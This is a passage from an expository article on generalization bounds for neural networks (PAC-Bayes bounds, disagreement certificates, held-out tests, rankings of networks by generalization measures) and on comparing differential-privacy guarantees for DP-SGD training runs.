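(In practice, researchers can't follow the gradient of the error rate, which changes in jumps. They use a smooth loss instead, and the theorem requires it to have a maximum. Bazinet and colleagues therefore stop the network from giving any of ten classes a probability below 1 in 10,000, which caps the loss at 9.21.)

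If a network trained in this way makes fewer errors on new data than one trained normally, that test result is evidence that the training method works on such data. A bound of 131% still allows the network to be wrong about everything, so any assurance about this network has to come from the test result.

Minimizing a bound can also produce a worse model than ordinary training. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on half of the training data from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, then trained a small add-on with the rest. The bound they used penalizes the number of bits needed to describe the add-on. After an extensive search, the best bound came from an add-on of about 30 bytes, which barely improved the network, if at all. The combined model had a test error of 14.95%, compared with 5.84% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

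Tight PAC-Bayes bounds for networks can depend heavily on a good prior. In another experiment, Bazinet and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network on 60% or 70% of the training data, centred the prior on the trained network, and computed the bound on the remaining data. This is legitimate because the prior doesn't depend on the examples used in the bound. The bound was 14.04%, close to the test error of 11.33%, but the KL was only 1.62, compared with thousands in the example above. The final stage of training had hardly moved the predictor from the prior, so the bound came, in effect, from testing an already trained network on data it had not seen.

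### The price of choosing

For a fixed prior, the PAC-Bayes theorem covers every posterior at once, so a researcher can compute the bound for a million posteriors, choose the posterior with the smallest bound, and still quote that bound. The radius-margin bound, by contrast, is proved only for settings fixed before anyone looks at the data, so it may no longer be valid once someone has tuned the settings to minimize it.

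Trying several priors loosens the bound. If each of K bounds fails with probability at most δ/K, all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing δ with δ/K adds ln K to the numerator of the PAC-Bayes bound, which is 6.9 for K = 1,000 and 13.8 for K = 1,000,000. The same correction applies to K separate models, each with its own prior. In the example with a KL of 5,000, choosing among a million candidates raises the limit only from 13.43% to 13.46%.

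This makes PAC-Bayes bounds attractive for searching through many models. The correction keeps the chosen model's bound valid, but whether that model has the smallest true error depends on how the slack varies among the candidates.

### Certificates from disagreement

Most PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a randomized network, while developers usually want to deploy an ordinary one. Bazinet and colleagues get around this by bounding the difference between two models. They start with the network they care about, the *target*, and train a second model, the *surrogate*, for which a good bound is available. If both give the same answer to an input, they are either both right or both wrong. Their error rates can therefore differ by no more than the probability that they disagree:

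|R(target) − R(surrogate)| ≤ Pr[target and surrogate give different answers].

Estimating this probability takes only unlabelled inputs that neither model has seen in training. If the two disagree on 100 of 10,000 such inputs, then with 99% confidence their true rate of disagreement is at most about 1.3%. Adding this 1.3% to the surrogate's bound gives a bound for the target. Kääriäinen and Langford used the same idea in 2005 to turn bounds for randomized classifiers into bounds for ordinary ones.

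The disagreement certificates are far tighter than the earlier bounds that apply to an unmodified network. For a target trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an older method based on the size of the weights gives an error bound of about 300 million percent, and another based on dividing the inputs into groups gives 87%. The disagreement certificates range from 1.8% to 21.5%, depending on the surrogate, and the target's measured error is 0.5%.

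They are much less useful for ranking a target against its surrogate, as the results for two kinds of surrogate show (all at 99% confidence).

| Data and type of surrogate | Surrogate's test error | Surrogate's bound | Target's test error | Target's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, compressed | 0.89% | 2.45% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
| MNIST, PAC-Bayes | 0.82% | 2.28% | 0.50% | 4.83% |
| CIFAR10, compressed | 14.95% | 20.15% | 5.84% | 35.06% |
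| CIFAR10, PAC-Bayes | 11.33% | 14.04% | 5.84% | 28.13% |

In every row, the model with the smaller bound has the larger test error. This is unavoidable when the target is the better model, because the method computes the target's bound by adding to the surrogate's bound a term that grows with the disagreement between the two models. Each time the target corrects one of the surrogate's mistakes, it increases the disagreement and therefore the target's bound.

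The inequality is more useful for checking whether two models are about equally good. Bazinet and colleagues took two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, and *quantized* them, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. With 4 bits per weight, the best quantized version of each model had an error rate provably within about 2 percentage points of the original's. Neither quantized version was simple enough for a non-vacuous compression bound of its own, so the comparison is sound even without a useful limit on either model's error. It doesn't show which version is better, but a developer may only need to know whether quantization has done serious damage.

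### Bounds for language models

The same experiments show why bounds on language models are hard to get. A model with a b-bit description can have a prior probability of about 2⁻ᵇ, which gives a KL of roughly 0.69b. For their surrogates, Bazinet and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained an add-on that they compressed to about 2 kilobytes. Its KL is about 11,000, which is small enough for a useful bound with hundreds of thousands of labelled reviews. GPT-2 itself has about 124 million weights. At 4 bits each, they would give a KL of more than 300 million, which is far too large for a useful bound with a few million reviews.

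With the small add-ons, Bazinet and colleagues proved non-vacuous bounds for both targets, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, while their measured losses were 0.012 and 0.010. Anyone choosing by the bounds would strongly prefer DistilBERT, though GPT-2 did slightly better in the test. Much of the difference between the bounds arose because GPT-2's surrogate imitated its target less closely.

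These limits concern sorting reviews into two classes. Bazinet and colleagues leave text generation to future work, but other research in 2026 has produced the non-vacuous bounds described earlier for GPT-2's text prediction and for much larger models on mathematics and coding tasks.

### Using a held-out test set

A simple alternative to all these methods is to count the model's errors on labelled examples held out of training. If the model makes k errors on m such examples, the upper limit on its true error rate is the largest rate at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2024) describes this as, by definition, the tightest bound on the error rate when the only assumption is that the examples are independent draws from the same source.

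If a network makes 200 errors on 10,000 held-out digits, the held-out bound on its error rate is about 2.2% at 95% confidence. The PAC-Bayes example with a training error of 2% and a KL of 5,000 gave a bound of 13%. In Kääriäinen and Langford's 2005 experiments, the PAC-Bayes bound was larger than the held-out bound in all eight cases where they computed both. For telling zeros from other digits, the PAC-Bayes bound was 2.52% and the held-out bound was 0.46%.

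The disagreement certificates are also looser than the bound a direct test would give. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR10 images to measure disagreement, and their best certificate for the target was 17.36%. If they had used the labels of those images to test the target directly, and it had made errors at its measured rate of 5.84%, the held-out bound would have been about 6.4% at the same confidence. Their best certificate also relied on a held-out test, because they trained the surrogate on a random part of the training data and tested it on the rest.

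Langford recommends the exact calculation over the common method of reporting the test error plus or minus two standard deviations. If a classifier makes no errors on a test set, the common method gives an interval of zero width, as if the classifier were never wrong. For 1,000 examples without an error, the exact method gives an upper limit on the true error of about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. It also gives a lower limit. For a weather classifier with 38 errors in 100 forecasts, Langford calculates that the true error is between 30% and 47%, at 90% confidence.

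The main condition is that the developer chooses the model before looking at the test examples. If the developer instead tests 1,000 models on the same 10,000 digits and picks one with 200 errors, correcting for that choice raises the limit on its error rate from about 2.2% to 2.6%. This increase is larger than in the PAC-Bayes example, but the resulting limit is still much tighter than the PAC-Bayes limit.

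A held-out test needs labelled examples that can't be used for training. Where labels are expensive and unlabelled inputs are plentiful, a disagreement certificate may be worth using even though it is looser. But for the standard loss used to train classifiers, Bazinet and colleagues could get useful certificates only by measuring disagreement on labelled examples removed before training, and someone who has those examples can test the target on them directly.

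## Experiments that ranked trained networks by their bounds

A developer who can't spare labelled examples for a held-out test could still use a loose bound to choose between networks, if the bound ranked them correctly. To test whether bounds do this, researchers train many networks with different settings, compute a bound for each, and compare the ranking by bound with the ranking by *generalization gap*, which is a network's error on new data minus its error on the training data. Because only the order matters, they often drop a bound's constants and smaller terms and keep the part that differs most between networks, such as the size of the weights. They call the result a *generalization measure*.

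The usual score is Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau). Each pair of networks counts as 1 if the measure and the gap put the pair in the same order and −1 if they disagree, and τ is the average over all pairs. For example, if four networks have bounds of 120%, 150%, 200% and 400%, and gaps of 3, 5, 4 and 9 percentage points, only one of the six pairs, the second and third networks, is in the wrong order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and a random one about 0. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, or 83% here. All four bounds are vacuous, which does not affect the score.

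### Good averages and bad comparisons

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large experiment of this kind. They chose seven training settings and three values for each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs. With repeats and a second dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, because otherwise differences in training loss alone would have predicted much of the ranking.

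The table gives Kendall's τ for six of the measures, first over all pairs of networks and then for networks that differ in only one setting. (The learning rate is the size of the training steps, depth is the number of layers, and dropout means switching off random units during training.)

| Measure | All pairs | Learning rate | Depth | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
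| Number of weights | −0.18 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| Relative sharpness | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The spectral bound, which grows with the maximum amount each layer can stretch its input, ranked only 23% of pairs correctly. In the other 77%, the network with the larger bound had the smaller generalization gap. Dropout may be part of the reason, because it usually shrinks the gap but seems to make the weights larger.

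The most successful measures concern sharpness, which is how much perturbing the weights raises the training error. The PAC-Bayes bound uses random perturbations, and the sharpness bound uses the most harmful one. The measure in the last row, which is one ingredient of a bound, scales the perturbation to the size of each weight. It ranked 74% of pairs correctly, better than the sharpness bound.

The path norm adds up the products of the weights along every route through the network. Its overall score is 0.37, barely above the 0.36 that Jiang and colleagues calculated for a measure that depends only on depth and is otherwise random. To identify measures like this, they also computed τ separately for each of the seven settings and averaged the results. On this average, the depth-only measure scores 0.11, the path norm 0.31 and relative sharpness 0.52.

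Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that this average can still hide failures. For example, a measure that is always right in nine kinds of comparison and always wrong in a tenth has an average τ of 0.8.

They therefore looked for each measure's worst comparison between two configurations that differed in one setting, such as four layers against five. They trained ten networks per configuration, with different random seeds, and ranked all 100 pairings, ignoring differences in the gap that were within measurement noise. Across 24 measures, this came to about 1.6 million rankings. Every measure was wrong for all the pairings in at least one comparison.

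The failures varied by setting. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when the number of layers rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Most measures worked when the training set size changed, but some bounds based on weight size grew with more data, although more data generally shrinks the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between layer widths passed the noise filter, because changing the width hardly affected the gap.

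Dziugaite and colleagues wanted a theory that explains generalization, and a single consistent failure is strong evidence against such a theory. A developer can tolerate some mistakes but needs to know which comparisons they occur in, and an overall τ doesn't show this.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Gastpar and colleagues started from the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which showed that none of the bounds was tight in every case. Their first theorem, described earlier, covers bounds computed only from the training set and the trained model. Another of their results covers bounds that use a full description of the training algorithm. If an algorithm learns some family of patterns well, no bound for it can be tight across all data sources, provided the range of possible patterns is rich enough and there is too little data to determine which pattern is true.

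One example has 11 labels and a family of rules in which any two rules agree on only 1/11 of the inputs. A model that has learned one of these rules therefore has an error rate of 0% if the rule is correct and about 91% if it isn't. For a natural class of algorithms, when the training set is too small to determine the rule, any estimate of the model's error rate is off by about 45 percentage points or more at least 40% of the time. Choosing between 0% and 91% by coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

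These theorems are about how close a bound is to the true error. They don't cover whether bounds can rank models correctly, which even vacuous bounds can do.

No measure computed only from the training data and the models can rank every pair of models correctly in every situation. Suppose two models fit the training data perfectly but disagree about new inputs. Either could be the better model, depending on which is right about the new inputs. The training data and the models are the same in both cases, so the measure gives the same ranking in both and must be wrong in one.

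But this argument and the theorems range over all kinds of data, including kinds that look nothing like photographs. A bound could still rank ordinary image classifiers well because their images and labels follow patterns that networks tend to learn. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state such assumptions about the data or the algorithm. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a bound ranks a particular kind of network correctly.

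### Changing the optimizer

Later experiments suggest that the good scores of some measures depend on details of training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if small changes in training can greatly change its value or trend while hardly affecting the network's performance. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset and tracked one measure, the path norm.

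When the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) was SGD with momentum, the path norm began at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. The test error also fell, so the measure had the right trend. With Adam, another common optimizer, and the same learning rate, the path norm was near 0.1 and didn't consistently rise or fall. With Adam and a tenth of that learning rate, it began between 100,000 and a million, then fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error was much the same in all three cases. A developer comparing the two Adam networks could therefore find that their path norms differed by a factor of a million, even though they performed almost equally well.

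One cause is that the size of the weights can change without changing any answer. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, where multiplying the weights by ten doesn't move the separating plane but makes a bound proportional to the size of the weights ten times larger. Zhang and Louis prove a similar result for many modern networks, whose normalization layers cancel out the scale of the weights. Training with an exponentially growing learning rate can give exactly the same predictions at every step as an ordinary run, while the weights become enormous.

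The PAC-Bayes measure that Jiang and colleagues tested was less sensitive to such changes, but it didn't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones. Zhang and Louis trained the same network with the same settings on MNIST digits, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. The test error was clearly lowest for the digits and highest for CIFAR10, yet the measure had nearly the same value for all three.

A bound based on the network's function, rather than its particular weights, did much better. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights would fit all the training labels, which is higher for simpler tasks. On two-class versions of the three datasets, this bound was close to the true error and ranked the datasets correctly. But it ignores the optimizer and the learning rate, so it gives the same value for a network trained with SGD and one trained with Adam, and can't help a developer choose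 between training methods.

Zhang and Louis accept the objection that optimizers affect generalization, so a good measure should respond to them. They criticize only measures that change a lot when the predictions and the test error stay the same. That seems reasonable, but a stable measure can still rank networks badly. The number of weights is perfectly stable by their test, because it doesn't change during training, yet in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, ranking networks by it did worse than chance.

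A tight bound isn't necessarily a good explanation. Zhang and Louis examined a family of unusually tight bounds for compressed networks and found that the complexity penalty barely changed as the training set grew. The bounds were tight mainly because they included the compressed network's training error, which was large and close to its test error.

### When a small gap goes with a high error

A network's error on new data is its training error plus the gap. Jiang et al. and Dziugaite et al. trained their networks to nearly the same training loss, so a network with a smaller gap generally had a lower error on new data too. In ordinary use, training losses differ, and a network with a smaller gap can have a higher error on new data.

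Suppose one network has an error of 1% on its training data and 10% on new data, a gap of 9 points, and another has errors of 12% and 15%, a gap of 3 points. A measure that ranks networks perfectly by gap will rank the second network higher, even though it does worse on new data. A network that answers "cat" to every picture has almost no gap, however high its error is.

In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of image network on clean CIFAR10 photographs and tested them on corrupted and perturbed versions. They used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets, without using the altered images. They scored each pick by its *regret*, which is 0 for the network with the smallest gap in the set and 1 for the one with the largest.

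| How the network was chosen | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input | 0.14 |
| Accuracy on clean held-out images | 0.18 |
| Loss on the training images | 0.20 |
| At random | 0.39 |
| Loss on clean held-out images | 0.44 |

The best measures easily beat random choice, but their lead over accuracy on clean held-out images is well within the uncertainty. The results cover networks with a low training loss, and Nakai and colleagues did not fix the cut-off in advance. More importantly, the regret is measured on the gap. Nakai and colleagues warn that the network with the smallest gap may have lower accuracy on both clean and altered images, so the table doesn't show which method finds the most accurate network.

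How well a measure ranked the gaps also depended on the kind of network and the kind of comparison. Measures of calibration, which compare a network's confidence with how often it is right, had an average τ of 0.36 on the corrupted images for one kind of network and below 0.1 for the other two. Many measures did about as well as chance or worse when only the learning rate differed, but they did better when only the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) differed. Some measures that ranked networks poorly on clean images ranked them fairly well on altered ones.

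Nagarsekar and colleagues tested whether a measure could be used to choose the best network for unfamiliar data. People usually choose the network with the lowest loss on validation data, which are held-out examples resembling the training data. This can fail when the network is used on different data. In Hydrophobic Core, one of their protein tasks, the training and validation data contain only the less functional half of the protein variants, and the network has to predict how well the other half work.

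They ran eight such tests, five on properties of drug molecules, two on proteins and one on how cancer cells respond to unfamiliar drugs. For each test they trained 48 networks with different learning rates, weight decay, dropout, width and depth, and repeated the procedure 20 or 30 times with new settings. On the molecule tests, ranking the networks by validation loss matched ranking them by loss in use fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.77. (These are Spearman correlations, which also run from −1 to 1.) The correlation was 0.19 for the cancer drugs and about zero for the proteins, so a substitute for validation would have been most useful on those tests.

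Their own measure, derived from the curvature bound mentioned earlier, is the average squared activity of the network's units. (Curvature is a form of sharpness.) For the last layer of a network with one output and m training examples, they prove that

A/m ≤ curvature ≤ A,

where A is the largest average activity in any batch of examples. With 1,000 examples, a network with A = 1 has a curvature between 0.001 and 1, and one with A = 500 has a curvature between 0.5 and 500. The ranges overlap, so the network with 500 times the activity could have the lower curvature. To compare networks of different shapes, Nagarsekar and colleagues also divided by the width and averaged over the layers, two steps that the proof doesn't cover.

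On the molecule tests, choosing networks by their measure worked about as well as choosing by validation. In one test of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the average error was 0.649 with the measure, 0.650 with validation and 0.673 with a random choice. But the measure wasn't reliably better than validation where validation was weakest. On Hydrophobic Core, choosing by a combination of the two gave a higher error than validation alone in 22 of 30 repeats and a lower one in 5. Choosing the network with the fewest weights did better than validation there.

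On Amylase, the other protein task, the measure beat validation in all 20 repeats by picking the collapsed networks described earlier, since it is close to zero for a network whose units have stopped responding. The typical squared error was 1.15, against 2.54 for validation, but a network that always predicts the training average also gets 1.15. In 18 of the 20 repeats, none of the networks that still worked could beat that constant prediction, because the new protein variants were so unlike the old ones.

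The collapsed networks had a lower error, but they were useless for finding promising protein variants because they gave every variant the same score and so couldn't rank them. When Nagarsekar and colleagues removed all networks with more than half their units dead, the measure's advantage was no longer statistically significant. They recommend using such measures only as an additional check until one beats validation at choosing models.

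### A correlation of 0.99

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between one term of its bound and test error across six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Than and Phan conclude that the term is an accurate guide for comparing models.

To compute it, they divide the space of images into 200 regions and measure the network's error rate in each one. They multiply each error rate by the square root of the region's share of the images and add up the results. But they measure these error rates on the same ImageNet validation images used for the networks' published test errors.

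The test error is also a sum of the regional error rates, but each is multiplied by the region's share instead of the square root of that share. If every region held the same number of images, the term would be 14.1 times the test error and the correlation would be exactly 1. The regions differ in size, but the term is still between 10 and 12 times the test error for all six networks. The correlation of 0.99 therefore mostly reflects that both quantities are computed from the same held-out errors. It is not evidence that a bound computed from training images can rank networks.

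Than and Phan also give a bound that can be computed from the training images, and it is non-vacuous for all 30 ImageNet networks they tried. To make it computable, they replaced the regional error rates with the highest possible value, so only the training error makes the bound differ between networks. With their simplest division into regions, the bound is the training error plus 36.651 percentage points for all 30 networks.

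This bound therefore ranks the networks exactly as their training errors do. Its correlation with test error across the 30 networks is 0.74, and it orders 317 of the 435 pairs correctly, which gives a τ of 0.46. The network with the smallest bound, a vision transformer at 40.1%, has a test error of 20.3%, and 18 of the other networks have lower test errors. The network with the lowest test error, 11.8%, has a bound of 42.2%.

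## Private training runs that share the same privacy budget

The bounds in the last two sections limit a network's errors. A network can also reveal the data it learned from, and a developer who wants a proved limit on this usually trains it with *differentially private stochastic gradient descent*, or DP-SGD. Two training runs with the same privacy budget, a pair of values ε and δ, can protect people very differently, even though developers use these budgets to compare runs.

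*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard form of the method. Each training step goes as follows.

1. The program picks each training example independently with a fixed probability q.
2. For each picked example, it computes a gradient, a list of small corrections to the weights.
3. It clips each gradient, which means that if the gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
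4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and divides by the expected number of picked examples.
5. It uses the result to adjust the weights, and a procedure called a privacy accountant adds the step's privacy loss to a running total.

Clipping makes a proof possible. Without it, one unusual record could have an enormous gradient that no reasonable amount of noise would hide. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is, so no one's record can change the sum by more than 1. The random picking also protects people, because a step reveals little about a person whose record it probably didn't use. (Even σ needs care in comparisons. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) points out that some papers give the noise itself as σ, instead of its ratio to C.)

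The calculated budget depends on the accountant as well as the training. For a run with q = 1%, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues calculated ε ≈ 9.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵ with the best general theorem of the time. With their own accountant, which uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian, they got ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run.

Privacy accounting has improved so much since then that Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, treat its results for DP-SGD as exact. The improvement removes most of the gap between the proven bound and the true worst case, but summarizing the result is still a problem.

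### One method, many budgets

A method that adds Gaussian noise satisfies infinitely many pairs at once. If one person can change the result by at most μ standard deviations of the noise, the smallest valid δ for each ε is

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

This curve is the method's *privacy profile*. To see what the different pairs are worth, consider an attacker who wants to know whether a certain person's record was in the data. His false positive rate, α, is how often he says yes when the record was not there. His true positive rate is how often he says yes when it was. A single pair limits the true positive rate to the smaller of

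e^ε · α + δ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − α − δ).

The table applies these limits to a method with μ = 1 and an attacker with a false positive rate of 10%.

| ε | Smallest valid δ | Limit on true positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 96% |
| 4.4 | 0.00001 | 99% |
| 5.8 | 0.00000001 | 99.7% |

Every row is true of the same method. The attacker's best possible rate is 38.9%, so the pair with ε = 1 gives a nearly exact bound, while the pair with δ = 10⁻⁵ rules out almost nothing. Yet developers usually report a pair like the second, because a large δ by itself would allow the whole-record releases described earlier.

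Dong and colleagues proved that the full set of pairs contains the same information as the *trade-off curve*, which gives the attacker's lowest possible miss rate at each false positive rate. They also showed that no single pair can exactly describe the combined effect of several private steps in a row, and DP-SGD takes thousands of such steps.

### The same pair with different protection

Suppose two developers each train for a single step, and both report ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The full run uses every record, with noise σ = 0.60. The sampled run includes each record with 10% probability and uses less noise, σ = 0.44. The table shows how well the best possible attacker can tell whether a person's record was in the dataset.

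| False positive rate | True positives, full run | True positives, sampled run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 17% |
| 1% | 25% | 5.6% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 135,000 | 1 in 113,000 |

The sampled run is much safer against most attackers, because 90% of the time the person's record was not used in training. It is slightly worse against an attacker who claims a record was used only when he is almost certain, because its weaker noise occasionally makes the record's presence clearer. The trade-off curves cross at a false positive rate of around 1 in 100 million.

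The privacy profiles also cross at the (ε, δ) pair the developers reported. At ε = 1, the smallest valid δ is 0.39 for the full run and 0.03 for the sampled run. At ε = 10, the full run has the smaller δ, by a factor of about eight. The developers tuned the noise until both runs had the same ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, which made the runs equal at one point that matters only for attacks with a tiny false positive rate.

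### Blackwell's theorem and the cost of a wrong choice

The theorem by David Blackwell mentioned earlier settles when one method is at least as safe as another against every attacker. As Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, restate it for privacy, the following conditions are equivalent:

- the attacker's rate of misses is at least as high against method 1 as against method 2, for every false positive rate;
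- method 1 has a δ at least as small for every ε (negative values included);
- the attacker's lowest possible error rate is at least as high against method 1, whatever odds he starts with.

If these conditions hold, method 1's output is no more useful than method 2's for any purpose, including honest ones. If the curves cross, neither method dominates. Kaissis and colleagues write that the curves usually cross for DP-SGD.

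They therefore measure how much a developer could regret a choice. The attacker starts with some odds that the person's record was in the data, sees the output and makes his best guess about whether it was. The *Δ-divergence* is the most, over all starting odds, that his error rate could be lower against the chosen method than against the alternative. Choosing the method with the smaller Δ-divergence follows the minimax-regret rule from the discussion of Manski's work.

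In the example above, an attacker who starts with even odds guesses wrong 20% of the time against the full run and 46% of the time against the sampled run. The regret from choosing the full run is therefore at least 26 percentage points, compared with less than one in a billion for the sampled run. Neither run dominates, but most people would readily choose the sampled run.

Kaissis and colleagues found the same pattern in realistic settings. They started with a 500-step run that picked each example with a probability of 1% and had noise σ = 0.54. They then raised the probability to up to 90% and the number of steps to up to 1,500, each time adding enough noise to keep ε at 8 and δ at 10⁻⁵. The regret from switching to the new run reached about 12 points. In a similar set of runs, all at ε = 4, a switch with a regret of 12 points made an attacker 15% more likely to reconstruct a training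 record. This figure comes from an upper bound that real attacks match almost exactly.

Large batches and many steps are also the settings developers favour, because they improve accuracy. In 2022, De and colleagues trained seven networks on CIFAR10 photographs, all at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and found σ = 3 the most accurate. Kaissis and colleagues later calculated that the regret, compared with a run at σ = 2, rose steadily with σ. Moving from σ = 2 to σ = 3 therefore improved accuracy but reduced privacy, even though the reported budget stayed the same. The runs with σ above 3 were both less accurate and less private than the run at σ = 3.

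### Budgets quoted at different values of δ

Budgets are even harder to compare when δ differs, and δ has no standard value. Some developers set it slightly below one divided by the number of people in the dataset, and others make it as small as the failure probabilities in cryptography. Gomez and colleagues compare a Gaussian method with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ to another with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The first is more private against every attacker, even though its ε is larger. Its μ is 1.26, compared with 1.31 for the second, and at δ = 10⁻⁵ its ε would be about 5.7.

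Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, warn that an organization can report a smaller ε by choosing a larger δ. For the method with μ = 1, raising δ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowers ε from 5.8 to 4.4 without changing anyone's privacy.

A single (ε, δ) pair can also make a run look far less private than it is. Gomez and colleagues examined one of De and colleagues' runs, which had noise σ = 9.4 and 2,000 steps that each used about a third of the photographs. Its trade-off curve limits an attacker with a 10% false positive rate to a 61% true positive rate. The run's pair at δ = 10⁻⁵, taken alone, limits the same attacker only to 99.95%.

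### One number for the whole curve

Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ instead. For a method that isn't exactly Gaussian, they compute the full trade-off curve and find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never indicates more protection than the method gives. The resulting guarantee is valid, though it may be loose. The run with the 61% limit has μ = 1.57.

Dong and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for privacy, in which the combined trade-off curve of many small private steps approaches a Gaussian one, much as the sum of many small random numbers approaches a bell curve. In one of their examples, the match is close after ten steps. Since Gaussian trade-off curves never cross, long runs tend to become comparable even when their individual steps aren't.

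Gomez and colleagues check the fit by computing a regret, the Δ-divergence between the method's true curve and the curve implied by the reported number. For the same run, the regret is 0.10% for μ and 21.70% for the pair at δ = 10⁻⁵. They suggest treating μ as a complete description if its regret is below 1%, in which case μ overstates an attacker's advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) by at most 2 percentage points. In their tests, DP-SGD met this standard whenever σ was at least 2 and the run had at least 400 steps.

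The regret also limits how far a ranking by μ can go wrong. Suppose run 1 has a smaller μ than run 2. Because a smaller μ gives a stronger guarantee, an attacker's error rate against run 1 is at least the rate that run 2's μ guarantees. That guaranteed rate is below the attacker's true error rate against run 2 by at most run 2's regret. So if run 2's regret is 0.10%, choosing run 1 can lower the attacker's error rate by at most 0.10 percentage points. A comparison of bounds needs a limit like this on how loose the bounds are, and here a developer can compute it.

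But the regret is an absolute difference, so it barely reflects attacks that rarely succeed. In the example of the full and sampled runs, the regret is less than one in a billion, even though the most cautious attackers have a 20% higher success rate. A developer concerned about such attackers should look directly at that end of the curve.

### Where the Gaussian number fits badly

The coin-flip survey from the start has ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, so an attacker with a 1% false positive rate can reach a true positive rate of at most 3%. The smallest valid μ for the survey is about 1.35, which would allow a true positive rate of 16% at the same false positive rate. In general, a method that strictly limits every probability ratio looks worse when described by μ, because Gaussian noise has no such limit.

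Some methods have no finite μ. If a method publishes a random person's whole record with some small probability, an attacker who sees the record knows for certain that the person was in the data, which can't happen with Gaussian noise. A proof of a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero doesn't rule this out, so it never implies a finite μ. For several other techniques, including some that privately choose the best of several options, nobody has yet worked out the full curve.

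Terada and colleagues show how the choice of number can decide a comparison. They add either Gaussian or Laplace noise of the same variance to a count. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

| False positive rate | True positives, Laplace | True positives, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| 25% | 63.2% | 51.3% |
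| 50% | 81.6% | 76.0% |

Laplace noise is safer in the top three rows and Gaussian noise in the bottom two. The usual pairs are ε = 1 with δ = 0 for Laplace and ε = 4.49 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for Gaussian, so an agency that compares pairs will prefer Laplace. An agency that compares values of μ will prefer Gaussian, because μ is 1.03 for Laplace and 0.71 for Gaussian. Each measure is exact or nearly exact for one method and loose for the other, and the method with the loose value looks less safe.

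They propose choosing a false positive rate and reporting the ε that would give the same limit there if δ were zero. If g is the limit on true positives at false positive rate α, this ε is the larger of ln(g/α) and ln((1 − α)/(1 − g)). For the run with the 61% limit, it is about 1.8 at a false positive rate of 10% and 3.1 at 1%, compared with the official 8. Comparing these values always ranks two limits correctly at the chosen rate, but it gives no information about other rates, and someone has to decide which rate matters.

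### How small should μ be?

Most advice about acceptable privacy budgets is given in terms of ε, so an organization that switches to μ needs to convert it. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule, where ε is the limit the organization would have set with δ = 0. They consider μ = ε/3 acceptable when low-probability events don't matter.

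There is no exact conversion between ε with δ = 0 and μ, the privacy parameter for Gaussian noise. With δ = 0, the ratio of an attacker's true positive rate to its false positive rate never exceeds e^ε, but with Gaussian noise the ratio keeps growing as the attacker becomes more selective. At μ = 1, it can reach 9 for a false positive rate of 1%, and 55 for a rate of 1 in 100,000.

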